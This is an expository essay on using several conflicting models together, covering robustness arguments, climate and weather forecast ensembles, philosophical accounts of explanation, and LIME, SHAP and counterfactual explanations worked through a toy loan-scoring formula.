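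Schupbach states his account formally. He measures how well a hypothesis H explains a finding E by

[P(H given E) − P(H given not-E)] / [P(H given E) + P(H given not-E)],

which runs from −1 to 1. A new detection of a result supports H over a competing hypothesis if both explain the earlier detections, H strongly explains the new one, and the competitor would strongly explain its absence. Schupbach's proof assumes that both of these last two values are close to 1. In the example, the core's value for the new result is 0.87, and the simplification's value for its absence is 0.69. The scientist's confidence rises anyway, so the proof asks for more than is necessary. It is enough that the new result is more probable if the core is responsible than if it is not.

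### Can a mathematical fact be evidence?

Brian McLoone, Orzack and Sober renewed the criticism in 2025. Whether a model implies a result is a matter of logic. In standard probability theory, every logical truth always has probability 1, so learning one cannot make anyone more confident of anything. On this view, the figure of 0.95 in the example makes no sense, because the second model either implies the result or does not.

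In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (2026), Lehtinen replies that the standard theory describes a reasoner who already knows every consequence of her assumptions. Real modellers don't know whether a model yields a result until they have worked it out. He proposes two rules. When modellers derive a result from a new combination of assumptions that includes X, they should become more confident that the result depends on X. When they derive it without X, they should conclude that X is not necessary for it.

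Biologists have derived the Volterra principle without assuming that the moon is made of green cheese. So under the second rule, adding that premise to a model of predators and prey and deriving the principle again gives the premise no support. Lehtinen adds that a new derivation matters only if it removes an assumption that the modeller thought might be needed. The less the modeller trusted the link between core and result beforehand, the more confidence in it she can gain.

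This is a good answer to McLoone, Orzack and Sober, because mathematicians and modellers plainly do learn from calculations. The second rule needs care, though, when a result survives dropping either of two idealizations but not both, because it still depends on having at least one of them.

Lehtinen also criticizes Schupbach, arguing that a modeller who is nearly certain beforehand that the next model will give the result must already believe that the assumption she is changing is irrelevant, and so has almost nothing to learn. But Schupbach requires near-certainty only on the supposition that H is true. In the example, the scientist expects the result with probability 0.95 if the core is responsible, but only 0.575 overall, because she is undecided about whether it is. She can therefore still learn a lot from the next model.

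### Harris's dilemma

Harris accepts Schupbach's account of Brownian motion but denies that it applies to models with incompatible assumptions when scientists want to know whether a result is true of the target. Einstein's hypothesis explains why the grains moved in each experiment. But suppose several models of an epidemic imply that some measure will eradicate the disease. Even if the measure would work in the real population, that fact alone does not explain why the models imply it. The explanation has to add that the models are adequate for this question, and not by luck. For example, a model that assumes the liver breaks down a drug might predict the right concentration in the blood even though the kidneys break it down. Unless the location makes no difference to the concentration, the correct prediction would be a coincidence.

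The hypothesis to confirm is therefore that the result is true and that both models are adequate. Harris argues that a scientist whose two models make incompatible assumptions can never use it as Schupbach requires:

1. She may believe that at most one of the models can be adequate. The hypothesis that both are adequate then has probability zero.
2. She may believe that the difference between the models is irrelevant. She is then sure that they will agree, and no rival hypothesis predicts that they will disagree.
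3. She may not know whether the difference is relevant. Harris argues that this doesn't help, because she knows that the account fails either way.

The third step does not follow. A scientist who is unsure whether the difference matters gives some probability to the hypothesis that it doesn't and that both models are adequate, and some to the rival hypothesis that the result depends on a simplification in the first model. The two hypotheses make different predictions about the second model, which is what Schupbach's account needs. The scientist in the worked example is unsure in this way.

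Harris's story also includes a room where either everybody saw the murder or nobody did, and where all have agreed to give the same answer. The investigator doesn't know whether she is in this room or the one with a single witness. Suppose that the two rooms are equally likely, that the single-witness room is as before, and that the people in the other room have an even chance of being witnesses. The probability of guilt is then 37 percent after the first accusation and 53 percent after the second. The agreement between the two accusations makes it more likely that she is in the room with one common answer, where an accusation is stronger evidence of guilt.

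But if the chance that those people are witnesses is only 5 percent, the second accusation slightly lowers the probability of guilt, from 17 to 16 percent. So Harris is right that agreement between incompatible models need not support the truth of a result. Agreement can raise the probability that a difference between the models is irrelevant without making either model more trustworthy. Lehtinen's 2026 paper answers several critics of robustness but does not discuss this argument.

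Harris still sees some value in agreement. As more models agree, it becomes more likely that at least one of them is adequate. But this depends on how well the models cover the plausible ways of representing the target, which is a practical question for each set of models.

### Climate models as a test

Climate scientists often appeal to agreement among models. Schupbach cites a rough survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles since 1990 relying on it. In 2018 the philosopher Eric Winsberg illustrated Schupbach's account with climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a simulation gives a sensitivity above 2 °C. The figure might be a by-product of the simulation's coarse grid, so scientists halve the grid spacing and run it again. It might also come from how the simulation represents clouds, so they try another representation.

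Clouds are an important source of uncertainty because they form on scales smaller than a climate model's grid cells, which are typically 50 to 100 km wide. Modellers have to estimate their effect from averages over each cell, and different groups use different equations. A short calculation shows how much the predicted warming depends on clouds. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, and each degree of warming makes the Earth radiate about 3.2 watts per square metre more. With no other effects, the warming would stop at about 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker surfaces. According to the 2021 assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), these effects offset about 1.65 of the 3.2 watts, which raises the warming to 2.5 °C. Clouds would have to counteract the warming by about 0.4 watts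 per square metre for each degree to bring it down to 2 °C, but the IPCC's best estimate is that they reinforce it by about that amount.

The result that carbon dioxide warms the Earth therefore has a simple core, while the result that climate sensitivity exceeds 2 °C also depends on water vapour, ice and clouds. If every model misrepresented clouds in the same way, they could all give the same wrong figure.

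In 2021, Ryan O'Loughlin objected to Winsberg that real climate models differ in many respects at once, so agreement between two of them doesn't rule out any particular rival explanation. This fairly describes most comparisons between models from different institutes, but it applies less to experiments in which one group changes only the cloud equations of its own model.

Another difficulty is that institutes share computer code and build new models from old ones, so the models are not independent. In 2011 Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated how many independent models a set of 24 contained. They compared each model's simulation of the twentieth-century climate with observations and measured how similar the models' errors were. Two statistical methods gave estimates between about 7.5 and 9. Some models from different institutes also had similar errors.

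In 2023 Peter Kuma, Frida Bender and Aiden Jönsson studied the models' ancestry instead of their errors, using published descriptions to trace how 167 models had inherited their code, mainly the code for the atmosphere. Of these, 114 had taken part in the international comparisons on which the IPCC draws. The researchers sorted the models into 12 main families and found that models in the same family often have similar climate sensitivities.

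Both studies show that counting models overstates the evidence, but neither 8 nor 12 is the number of independent checks on a particular result. Harris points out that models that are similar overall may treat clouds differently, and that very different models may share the one assumption that matters. For climate sensitivity, scientists would need to know how many different treatments of clouds the set contains and whether these cover the plausible ones.

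A model's agreement is weaker evidence when the scientist doesn't know where its assumptions came from. In the worked example, suppose there is an even chance that the second model inherited the suspect simplification and so is certain to give the same result. Its agreement then raises the scientist's confidence in the core to only 0.62 instead of 0.83.

Lehtinen argues that agreement among climate models can still strengthen the case for future warming when combined with evidence about the past. Measured temperatures support the models' results for past warming, and so support the assumptions on which those results depend. If the models' projections depend on the same assumptions, the measurements support the projections too. Models with different cloud equations can show that the results for past and future warming both depend on the effect of carbon dioxide and not on one set of cloud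 equations, but only if both results hold across the models. If modellers checked only past warming, the projections might still be a product of the cloud equations.

Modellers also run simulations in which carbon dioxide doesn't rise, and these typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1 °C. This disagreement with the observations rules out the explanation that natural causes alone, as the models represent them, could have caused the warming.

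McLoone (2023), in *How to Think About Indirect Confirmation*, argues that this kind of indirect reasoning is unsound as philosophers usually state it, but can work if the probabilities meet certain conditions. One of his examples is Johannes Kepler's use of data about Mars's orbit to justify a claim about the Earth's orbit. That inference is reasonable if the same cause shapes both orbits. Inferring future warming from past warming likewise requires that the same processes continue to operate, but clouds could behave differently as the Earth warms. Lehtinen himself expects robustness to provide modest support.

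Adding another model of the same type may therefore be less useful than adding different evidence. Walmsley (2020), in *The strategy of model building in climate science*, recommends comparing models of different types, including models based on physical equations, models derived from data, and simpler models that people can understand. The IPCC went further in 2021, basing its estimate of climate sensitivity on studies of individual processes, the warming since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past. It concluded that sensitivity is very likely between 2 and 5 °C. The models available to it ranged from about 1.8 to 5.6 °C, so they did not quite agree even that sensitivity exceeds 2 °C. Each of the IPCC's lines of evidence relies partly on models, but they use different data and are open to different errors, much like Perrin's measurements of Avogadro's number.

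## From several models to an explanation or a prediction

Models often conflict, and a scientist who has several still has to issue one forecast or answer one question. She can choose a model for each question, average the models, keep only what they share, or combine them into one account. Weather forecasters have long records of how well choosing and averaging work. Philosophers who write about explanation disagree mainly about the last two options.

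### Choosing a model for each question

Hurricane forecasters want to know where a storm will go, how strong its winds will become and what the air around it is doing. Cangialosi, in *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*, lists which models suit each question at the US National Hurricane Center. Global models are good for track and surroundings but not for wind strength. Regional models are good for wind strength but less good for track. Statistical models, which use records of past storms, help with wind strength and surroundings, but forecasters don't use them for track. The new AI models, which learn patterns from past weather, are good for track and wind strength but not for analysing the surroundings.

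A forecaster who works this way can ignore the contradictions between the models because she never combines their answers. Chemists do the same when they use molecular orbital theory for spectra and valence bond theory for reactions. But the forecaster has to know which model to trust for which question, and Cangialosi notes that the model with the best track forecasts often changes from season to season.

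Choosing one model also fails when several good models answer the same question differently. Veit distinguishes the claim that scientists need different models for different aspects of a phenomenon from the stronger claim that they sometimes need several for a single aspect. If only the weaker claim is true, choosing one model for each aspect is enough. But if two equally trusted models predict that the same storm will hit different coasts, the forecaster needs another method.

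### Averaging the models

Suppose the temperature turns out to be 10 degrees, and three models had forecast 7, 12 and 14. Their average is 11, which is closer to the truth than any of them. To see why, let T be the true value, x a forecast and m the average of the forecasts. The error of each forecast splits into two parts:

x − T = (x − m) + (m − T).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the forecasts produces a cross term, 2(m − T) times the average of (x − m). This is zero, because the forecasts' distances above and below their own average cancel. What remains can be rearranged as

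(m − T)² = average of (x − T)² − average of (x − m)².

The squared error of the average therefore equals the average squared error minus the spread of the models. In the example, the squared errors are 9, 4 and 16, which average 9.67. The models' squared distances from their average, 11, are 16, 1 and 9, which average 8.67. The squared error of the average is 9.67 − 8.67 = 1.

| Forecasts (true value 10) | Average | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
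|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 12, 14 | 11 | 9.67 | 8.67 | 1 |
| 12, 13, 14 | 13 | 9.67 | 0.67 | 9 |
| 7, 12, 14, 30 | 15.75 | 107.25 | 74.19 | 33.06 |

The squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the members' average squared error, but it can be larger than the best member's. Forecasts of 12, 13 and 14 are all too high, so averaging them hardly helps, and the forecast of 12 beats the average. Adding a forecast of 30 to the original three increases the spread, but it increases the members' average squared error by more, so the average forecast gets worse. Averaging works best when each model is fairly good and the models err in different directions.

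Weisberg's own example of multiple-model idealization was weather forecasting. As Rohwer and Rice describe it, the US National Weather Service used three global models with conflicting idealizations because it had found that this gave the most accurate predictions. The Service now combines more than 30 model systems, which produce over 150 forecasts. The range of these forecasts is useful as well as their average. In January 2023, for example, one forecast from the main American model put snowfall at the 95th percentile of about 100 runs of American, European and Canadian models, so forecasters could tell that it was probably far too high.

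*Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) tested a blend of the Met Office's physics-based model of the UK and an AI model from the European weather centre. The blend forecast midnight temperatures at 130 sites from November 2024 to January 2025, one to five days ahead. At each range, it gave 80 percent of the weight to the more accurate model, which was the physics-based model up to four days ahead and the AI model at five. The blend beat both models at all five ranges, and also in a separate test on July 2025. However, the researchers used the same scores to choose which model got 80 percent of the weight and to judge the blend, which a working forecaster could not do.

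Their forecasts were probabilities that the temperature would exceed each of 41 thresholds. The temperature either exceeds a threshold or doesn't, so the true value is 1 or 0, and the averaging identity applies at every threshold. Each blended probability lies between those of the two models, so one model is always at least as close to the truth as the blend. The blend can still be more accurate over a season because the closer model is not always the same one. Suppose frost occurs on two nights, and one model gives it chances of 90 and 30 percent while the other gives 30 and 80 percent. The models' squared errors add up to 0.50 and 0.53. An equal blend gives 60 and 55 percent, and its squared errors add up to 0.36.

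Sop Nkuiate and colleagues also found that combining the AI model with the European centre's physics-based model, which made similar errors, worked less well than combining either with the British model. As with agreement among models, a second model adds less when it has the same errors as the first. In the United States, a combination of a physics-based and an AI-based system outperforms both on most major measures, according to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*.

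Hurricane forecasts give a longer record. The *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) measures skill as the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline. For track, the baseline uses only past storms and the storm's current motion. Three combined forecasts had the most skilful tracks for Atlantic storms from 2023 to 2025. The best single model, the European one, had about 5 percent less skill for most forecast ranges.

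In 2025 alone, however, an AI model from Google DeepMind slightly outperformed the center's official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and the official forecasts outperformed the usual combinations. This is consistent with the averaging identity, which doesn't guarantee that a combination beats its best member or a model outside it. For wind strength, by contrast, Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that a combination weighted by past performance had the best forecasts in 2026 up to 6 September, while Google's model did about as well as the official forecasts.

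### Why an accurate average is not an explanation

The averaging identity holds for any set of numbers, including guesses, because it depends only on the forecasts and the outcome. The success of an average is therefore evidence that the models' errors partly cancel. It doesn't show that any of the models is right about the causes of the weather, or that the models together are.

An average of several models' forecasts may not describe any possible weather. If half the models send a storm east of an island and half send it west, the average track crosses the island, where no model puts the storm. Manikin and Rudack's *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)* (2026) reminds users of this American forecast that the blend "is not a model". According to the National Weather Service's *NBM Webinar Notes* (2026), earlier versions could forecast 9.84 inches of rain at a place while giving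 only a 4 percent chance of more than 5 inches there, because the service computed the two figures separately. The service removed this inconsistency in version 5.0, which NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026) dates to 5 May 2026. When only one or two models predict a major event, blending still weakens the warning, which the service accepts as part of the design.

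A single model can also predict well without representing the causes well. *WP-MIP* (2026), the plan for a World Meteorological Organization comparison of models, describes AI systems whose ten-day forecasts are highly accurate but smoother than atmospheric physics allows.

Scientists can still use averages as evidence about a cause. If they run each climate model with and without rising carbon dioxide and average the differences, they get an estimate of how much warming the gas produces. But the explanation, that carbon dioxide traps heat, comes from the physics in the models, not from the averaging.

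### One explanation or several

Strevens holds that once someone has chosen how finely to describe an event, one canonical set of difference-makers explains it. Rohwer and Rice quote him describing the overlap between an idealized model and reality as "a standalone set of difference-makers". On this view, two models of a thin gas, one with round molecules and one with point molecules, give the same explanation of Boyle's law, because the shape of the molecules makes no difference to it. If two models disagree about a factor that does make a difference, at least one of them is wrong about it, and a scientist who found the canonical set could explain the event without using models that disagree.

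Potochnik (2018), in *Idealization and Many Aims*, argues that what produces understanding depends on what researchers want to know. They may therefore misrepresent even factors that make a difference to the phenomenon, if those factors don't matter to their immediate interests. Each model shows one causal pattern among many, and she expects scientists to keep using different representations of the same phenomenon.

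Suppose a herd loses 300 deer in a harsh winter when wolves are present. An ecologist who studies wolves uses a model that assumes normal food, in which wolves kill 100 deer. A colleague who studies food uses a model without wolves, in which 100 deer starve. The models contradict each other about the herd, and each leaves out something that made a difference. Potochnik can say that each ecologist understands the pattern she is interested in. Strevens can reply that neither has explained why the herd lost 300 deer.

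Chiara Lisciandra and Johannes Korbmacher argue that several models can support one explanation, since models that are inconsistent as wholes can still give coherent information about their target. Hochstein (2017) makes the stronger claim, in *Why one model is never enough*, that explaining a phenomenon always takes a collection of models. Scientists expect an explanation to identify mechanisms, reveal general patterns, allow prediction and permit control, and he argues that a model serves some of these goals only at the expense of others.

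In the deer example, the ecologists can take from one model that wolves kill deer and from the other that hunger does, and these claims are compatible. But together they account for only 200 deaths. The other 100 occurred because hungry deer are easier for wolves to catch, and neither model contains this fact, because each holds fixed the factor that the other varies. So several models can support one explanation, but the explanation may also need a fact that none of them contains.

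Whether Strevens or Potochnik is right depends partly on what counts as the same question. If both ecologists want to know why the herd lost 300 deer, the answer has to include wolves, hunger and their combined effect, and Strevens's view fits better. If one wants to know what removing the wolves would do in a normal winter, that is a different question, and her model may be enough to answer it. Strevens can accept this, since on his view the difference-makers depend on the event being explained. Potochnik's view differs from his only if two researchers can ask the same question and rightly leave out different difference-makers. Potochnik's critics can say that each researcher would then have only part of the answer.

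Rice (2021), in *Understanding Realism*, avoids the choice by separating what scientists understand from the models they use. For Rice, understanding the motion of the planets means having true beliefs about how they move and about how things would have been different if, say, the Earth had a much smaller mass. As in his treatment of the nuclear models, scientists can learn such facts from models that conflict. On this account, no model provides understanding in isolation, because scientists have to connect what they learn from it with what they already know. This explains how ecologists could use both deer models without contradiction. But they would still need evidence that each model is right about what depends on what, and that evidence cannot come from the models themselves.

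### Whether the false parts contribute to understanding

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that only the true or approximately true parts of a model add to understanding. The false parts are a convenience that makes calculation easier or helps people notice something. They support this with three steps, which they apply to the ideal gas law:

1. The assumption that molecules don't interact simplifies the derivation and draws attention to the fact that interactions are irrelevant in a thin gas.
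2. Physicists can reach the same conclusion without the false assumption, by using the virial expansion.
3. The idealized derivation is right about the irrelevance only because it matches the accurate one. If the interactions had not dropped out of the accurate derivation, the idealization would have misled physicists.

An opponent might say that people would never have noticed the truth without the falsehood. In reply, Sullivan and Khalifa imagine people who realize that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only because they believe that gas molecules are thinking beings who have banished him. That belief is too silly to count as a contribution to knowledge, even though it leads to a truth. Illusions and prejudices can also be very noticeable. Sullivan and Khalifa claim only that the examples of useful idealization so far are compatible with their view, and that anyone who thinks the falsehoods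 contribute more has to show it.

Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, takes the opposite view, arguing that scientists should leave some details out because they hide patterns. One of her examples, taken from Potochnik, is a drop of water breaking away from a tap. Near the breaking point, physicists can treat the water as a vertical line and ignore gravity, and the simplified model shows why drops of different liquids have the same shape when they break. Elgin says that even someone who had solved the full equations for every drop would not be in a position to see that gravity was irrelevant, or that the same pattern held for other liquids.

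Potochnik attributes the need for idealized models partly to the limits of human minds. Elgin thinks this undervalues the models. She compares them to microscopes, which let people see things nobody could see before, rather than to glasses, which correct a defect. She also compares them to calculus, which physicists do not regard as a crutch.

Elgin's definition rules out the Einstein story because it requires that a false model give access to facts about its target in a way that is not accidental. The silly belief about molecules leads to the truth only by luck. Still, the two sides are partly asking different questions. Sullivan and Khalifa ask what someone could infer from an accurate description with enough effort, while Elgin asks what people would notice in it. Both claims can be true, since a chemist could extract Hückel's rule from a list of exact energies but would be unlikely to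 notice it there without the simplified orbitals.

Sullivan and Khalifa's second step also requires a derivation that is accurate or close enough. Physicists have one for gases, but Elgin points out that nobody knows how to solve the full equations for drops. Luo and Chua would make this requirement easier to meet because they accept looser checks on an idealization, including measurement. But a measurement can confirm that drops have the same shape without showing why gravity is irrelevant to it, which the simplified model does show.

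If Sullivan and Khalifa are right, one accurate model could in principle provide all the understanding that a set of models does, whereas on Elgin's view people could lose some understanding if the accurate model replaced the set. The two sides' practical advice differs less, since Sullivan and Khalifa accept that scientists may keep an idealization forever for convenience.

### Why two hydrogen atoms bind

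A chemist who wants to explain the hydrogen molecule with valence bond (VB) and molecular orbital (MO) theory can try each of the four uses.

If she chooses a model for each question, she will use VB theory to explain why the molecule separates into two neutral atoms. She will use MO theory to explain why two hydrogen nuclei hold together even with a single electron, since that electron can spread over both nuclei. VB theory's picture of a shared pair of electrons doesn't apply to this charged molecule, which has a binding energy of about 2.8 electronvolts (eV). Both answers are good, but neither explains the full strength of the ordinary bond.

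If she averages the theories, she gets a binding energy of 2.92 eV, from 2.70 for MO theory and 3.14 for VB theory. The measured value is 4.75 eV. Both theories give too low a value, so the average is worse than VB theory alone. The average is better for the share of the time that both electrons are on one atom. MO theory gives 50 percent and VB theory gives zero, so the average is 25 percent, which is about right for a typical bond between identical atoms. But the average is 25 percent at every distance, while the real share falls to zero as the atoms separate. The average is a good estimate at one distance, but it doesn't explain why the share changes.

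She can begin an explanation by keeping only what the theories share. In both, the atoms bind because each electron can be near either nucleus, and the electrons must have opposite spins. With parallel spins, the two simple theories give the same function and predict that the atoms repel each other. But both theories also use the orbitals of free atoms. In the real molecule these orbitals shrink towards the nuclei, which strengthens the bond, and she could not learn this by comparing the two theories.

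If she joins the theories, she uses the improved function, in which the ionic terms have an adjustable weight. She then explains that the electrons gain energy by spreading over both nuclei, while their repulsion keeps them from being on the same atom as often as MO theory implies. This is the best of the four answers. It comes from a single model, so it no longer contains a contradiction.

Strevens could regard the joined account, with the shrinking added, as a step toward the one explanation that the simple theories only approximate. Potochnik could point out that the separating molecule and the molecule with one electron still show different patterns. For Sullivan and Khalifa, the understanding comes from the spreading and the repulsion, which are real, and the figures of zero and 50 percent contribute nothing to it. Elgin could say that each theory makes one effect visible by exaggerating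 it. Few people could see either effect in the far more accurate 13-term function. The hydrogen case supports Sullivan and Khalifa in principle, though, because chemists can calculate from that function how often the electrons are close together.

### How to weigh models that disagree

The chemist can join the two theories by using quantum mechanics to calculate how much weight to give the ionic terms. No approximate function can have an energy below the molecule's true energy, so the weight that produces the lowest energy gives the closest estimate. Most scientists have no such rule for combining models that disagree.

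Forecasters have proposed several substitutes, one of which is to give every model the same weight. *modelimportance* (2026) recounts that during the COVID-19 pandemic, a forecasting hub in the United States combined models from more than 90 research groups. From November 2021, one of the hub's forecasts took the median, or middle value, of the eligible forecasts for cases and hospitalizations. A median limits the influence of an extreme forecast. For example, the median of 7, 12, 14 and 30 is 13, while the average is 15.75. Another of the hub's forecasts took a weighted median of forecasts from the models with the best past performance. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) notes that the equal-weight version was not always the most accurate on a given date, but its performance was stable over time.

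The American weather blend also weights models by past performance, usually over the last 60 to 120 days, and corrects their recent errors. This assumes that the next forecast will resemble recent ones. Manikin and Rudack show that in the first heat wave of the year, corrections based on late winter and spring raise temperatures that the models already forecast as very hot. For quantities such as visibility, forecasters have no reliable record of actual conditions to compare with the models, so experts assign fixed weights, a process that Manikin and Rudack call "very subjective".

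*modelimportance* describes software that values a model by what it adds to the combined forecast instead of by its own accuracy. The two measures can differ greatly. With forecasts of 7, 12 and 14 and a true value of 10, the most accurate forecast is 12, but dropping it would reduce the squared error of the average from 1 to 0.25. Dropping the 7 would increase it to 9, because 7 is the only forecast below the true value. Forecasters have to judge a model's contribution over many forecasts, because a single case is weak evidence.

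All these ways of setting unequal weights except the experts' judgement require outcomes to compare with the models. An explanation has no such outcome. The measured binding energy of hydrogen can show that a theory's number is wrong, but a theory can also get the number right for the wrong reasons. The philosophers' accounts don't solve this problem. On Strevens's account, scientists should keep the model that is right about the difference-makers, but they may not know what those are. On Potochnik's, they should consider their aims, which doesn't help when two models serve the same aim. Lisciandra and Korbmacher appeal to coherent information, but when two models conflict on the point in question, coherence alone doesn't settle which to believe.

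When there is no general rule, scientists can sometimes measure the quantity on which the models differ. The two ecologists can count how many deer the wolves kill in mild and harsh winters instead of deciding how much weight each model of the herd deserves.

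## Several simplified explanations of one machine-learning system

Engineers use simplified models to explain the decisions of much more complicated machine-learning systems, but different methods of doing this often disagree about the same decision. The philosopher Emily Sullivan has proposed multiple-model idealization by name as a remedy for simplified explanations that fail on their own.

### Three ways to explain a decision

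A classifier is a program that gives an input a label, such as "reject" for a loan application or "cat" for a photograph. Many classifiers are neural networks, which consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by a set of weights, adds them up and passes on a signal if the total is large enough. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them whenever the network mislabels an example. Some networks have hundreds of billions of weights, so engineers can look up every one and still not know why the network rejected a particular application. Computer scientists call such a system a black box.

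Suppose a lender's system computes

score = I + 2S − 3 × min(D, 8),

where I, S and D are an applicant's income, savings and debt in thousands of euros. The last term uses the smaller of the debt and 8, so debt above 8,000 euros adds no further penalty. The system approves scores of 40 or more. An applicant with an income of 36,000, savings of 5,000 and debts of 12,000 scores 36 + 10 − 24 = 22, and the system rejects her. Engineers who couldn't see the formula, but could enter applications and read the scores, could explain the rejection in three ways.

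LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates the system near one case with a simple model. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs the system on each. It then fits a linear equation to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. If the copies differ from the original by only a few thousand euros, the equation is I + 2S − 24. An extra thousand in savings adds two points, an extra thousand in income adds one, and debt has no effect. In a well-known use of LIME, engineers found that a classifier was distinguishing wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

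SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides credit among the inputs using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. It starts with the average score and reveals the applicant's details one at a time. An input's share is the average change in the expected score when its value is revealed, across every possible order. The lender's formula adds its terms together, so each share is the applicant's term minus the average for that term. Suppose income contributes 40 points on average, savings contribute 16 and debt subtracts 9, for an average score of 47. The applicant's shares are then −4, −6 and −15, which add up to −25, the difference between the applicant's score of 22 and the average.

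A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision. The applicant needs 18 more points, and 9,000 more in savings would provide them.

| Input | Applicant's amount (thousands) | LIME: effect of one extra thousand | SHAP: share of the difference from the average | Change that would reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 36 | +1 | −4 | 18 more |
| Savings | 5 | +2 | −6 | 9 more |
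| Debt | 12 | 0 | −15 | 10 less |

Debt comes last in the LIME explanation and first in the SHAP explanation, although both describe the same formula correctly in their own terms.

### Can a false substitute explain?

Critics object that a LIME equation works differently from the network and sometimes gives a different answer, so it offers a rationalization, not an explanation. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replied that the ideal gas law also differs from real gases in these ways, yet it helps people understand them. He argued that LIME's distortions have three benefits typical of scientific idealizations. They make the explanation simple enough to follow. They flag what is irrelevant, for example by greying out the parts of a photograph that had no important effect on the label. They also focus attention on one pattern by leaving out others, including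 some that affect the system's behaviour. A loan applicant, for instance, may care more about small changes she could make than about enormous ones.

Sullivan reads this as a claim that the explanations are minimalist idealizations. Fleisher set aside the distinctions between kinds of idealization. The third benefit also fits the minimalist kind badly, because a minimalist idealization distorts only what makes no difference. His argument shows that a substitute can be false and still explain, but not that any particular LIME explanation succeeds, and he accepted that successful uses might be rare. His conference abstract *Idealization and Explainable AI* adds that the right idealization depends on the audience.

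### Sullivan's tests

Sullivan and Khalifa had earlier argued that only the true parts of a model add to understanding, and Sullivan asked whether the methods meet this minimalist standard. *SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) describes an idealization that failed. In 2021 a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed, to save computation, that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. The assumption put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it.

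She proposed three tests based on Strevens's requirement that an explanation should entail what it explains:

- Under the map test, the simplified account must give the same output as the system for every input.
- Under the elimination test, removing any of the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant must leave the decision unchanged.
- Under the probability test, one of the other rules must hold with a probability above some threshold.

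The LIME equation for the loan applicant fails the map test. If she had no debt, the equation would still give 22, but the system would give 46 and approve her. This failure is not very damaging, because LIME is only meant to imitate the system near one case. The equation also fails the elimination test, which is more serious, because the explanation treats debt as irrelevant even though removing the debt reverses the decision.

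The result of the elimination test depends on what "removing" means. If an engineer replaces the applicant's debt penalty with the average penalty of 9, her score is 37 and the system still rejects her. Strevens would instead leave her debt unspecified. Her debt could then be zero, so the other facts would not guarantee a rejection and debt would count as a difference-maker.

Sullivan cited a 2019 comparison in which the best method agreed with the black box in nearly 85 percent of cases and LIME often did worse. She doubted that even 80 percent agreement would be enough, and she knew of no experiment that applied the elimination test. She therefore based her conclusion that the methods often fail mainly on analyzing how they work.

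Counterfactual explanations can fail because people use them for different purposes. A lender may offer one to explain a rejection or to advise the applicant on how to get approved. Advice has to be right about the world as well as about the system. For example, the applicant could raise her savings by borrowing the 9,000 euros. Her debt would rise to 21,000 euros at no further penalty, and her score would be 36 + 28 − 24 = 40. The system would approve her, although she would be no better able to repay. Advice can also hide the reason for a decision, because useful advice has to leave out anything the applicant can't change, such as her sex, even if that was the main reason.

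### Using the explanations together

Sullivan suggested treating LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations as one multiple-model idealization, as chemists treat their two theories of bonding. Each method would then have to meet a less demanding standard, comparing the methods could help separate relevant inputs from irrelevant ones, and different users could get explanations suited to their purposes. People can also manipulate such explanations, and she thought using several methods would reduce this risk for now.

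She pointed out that nobody has a rule for weighing conflicting explanations, a problem scientists face with models in general. She added that several explanations may confuse or overload the people who receive them, so she thought the practice might be useful only to engineers who audit systems.

The first difficulty is smaller when people use each method for a different question. The loan applicant can use the counterfactual explanation to learn what would get her approved, and an auditor can use SHAP to learn why the applicant's score is below average. LIME shows how the score responds to small changes. Nobody needs to weigh these answers against one another, and they are compatible as long as nobody applies the LIME equation to large changes. But if the auditor wants to know whether debt contributed to the rejection, LIME and SHAP suggest opposite answers, and the auditor must find out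 which to trust.

### How often the methods disagree

In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues measured the disagreement among six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). A rank correlation is 1 when two methods put the inputs in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other. For the loan applicant, LIME and SHAP have a rank correlation of −0.5.

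A low correlation doesn't show that either method is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods measure the same quantity against the same baseline, and many comparisons don't meet this condition. The loan example doesn't meet it because LIME measures the effect of small changes, while SHAP measures the difference from an average applicant.

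More recent results are mixed. In a test on credit-risk data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ranked them differently. The two methods ordered about 20 of the 28 possible pairs the same way, compared with 14 expected by chance, which gives a pairwise rank correlation of 0.43. LIME's most important input, whether the borrower owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

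Some disagreement comes from randomness within one method. LIME chooses its altered copies at random, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that rerunning LIME changed its ranking more than recoding an input from exact numbers into bands did. An engineer should therefore check that repeated runs of LIME agree before interpreting its disagreement with SHAP.

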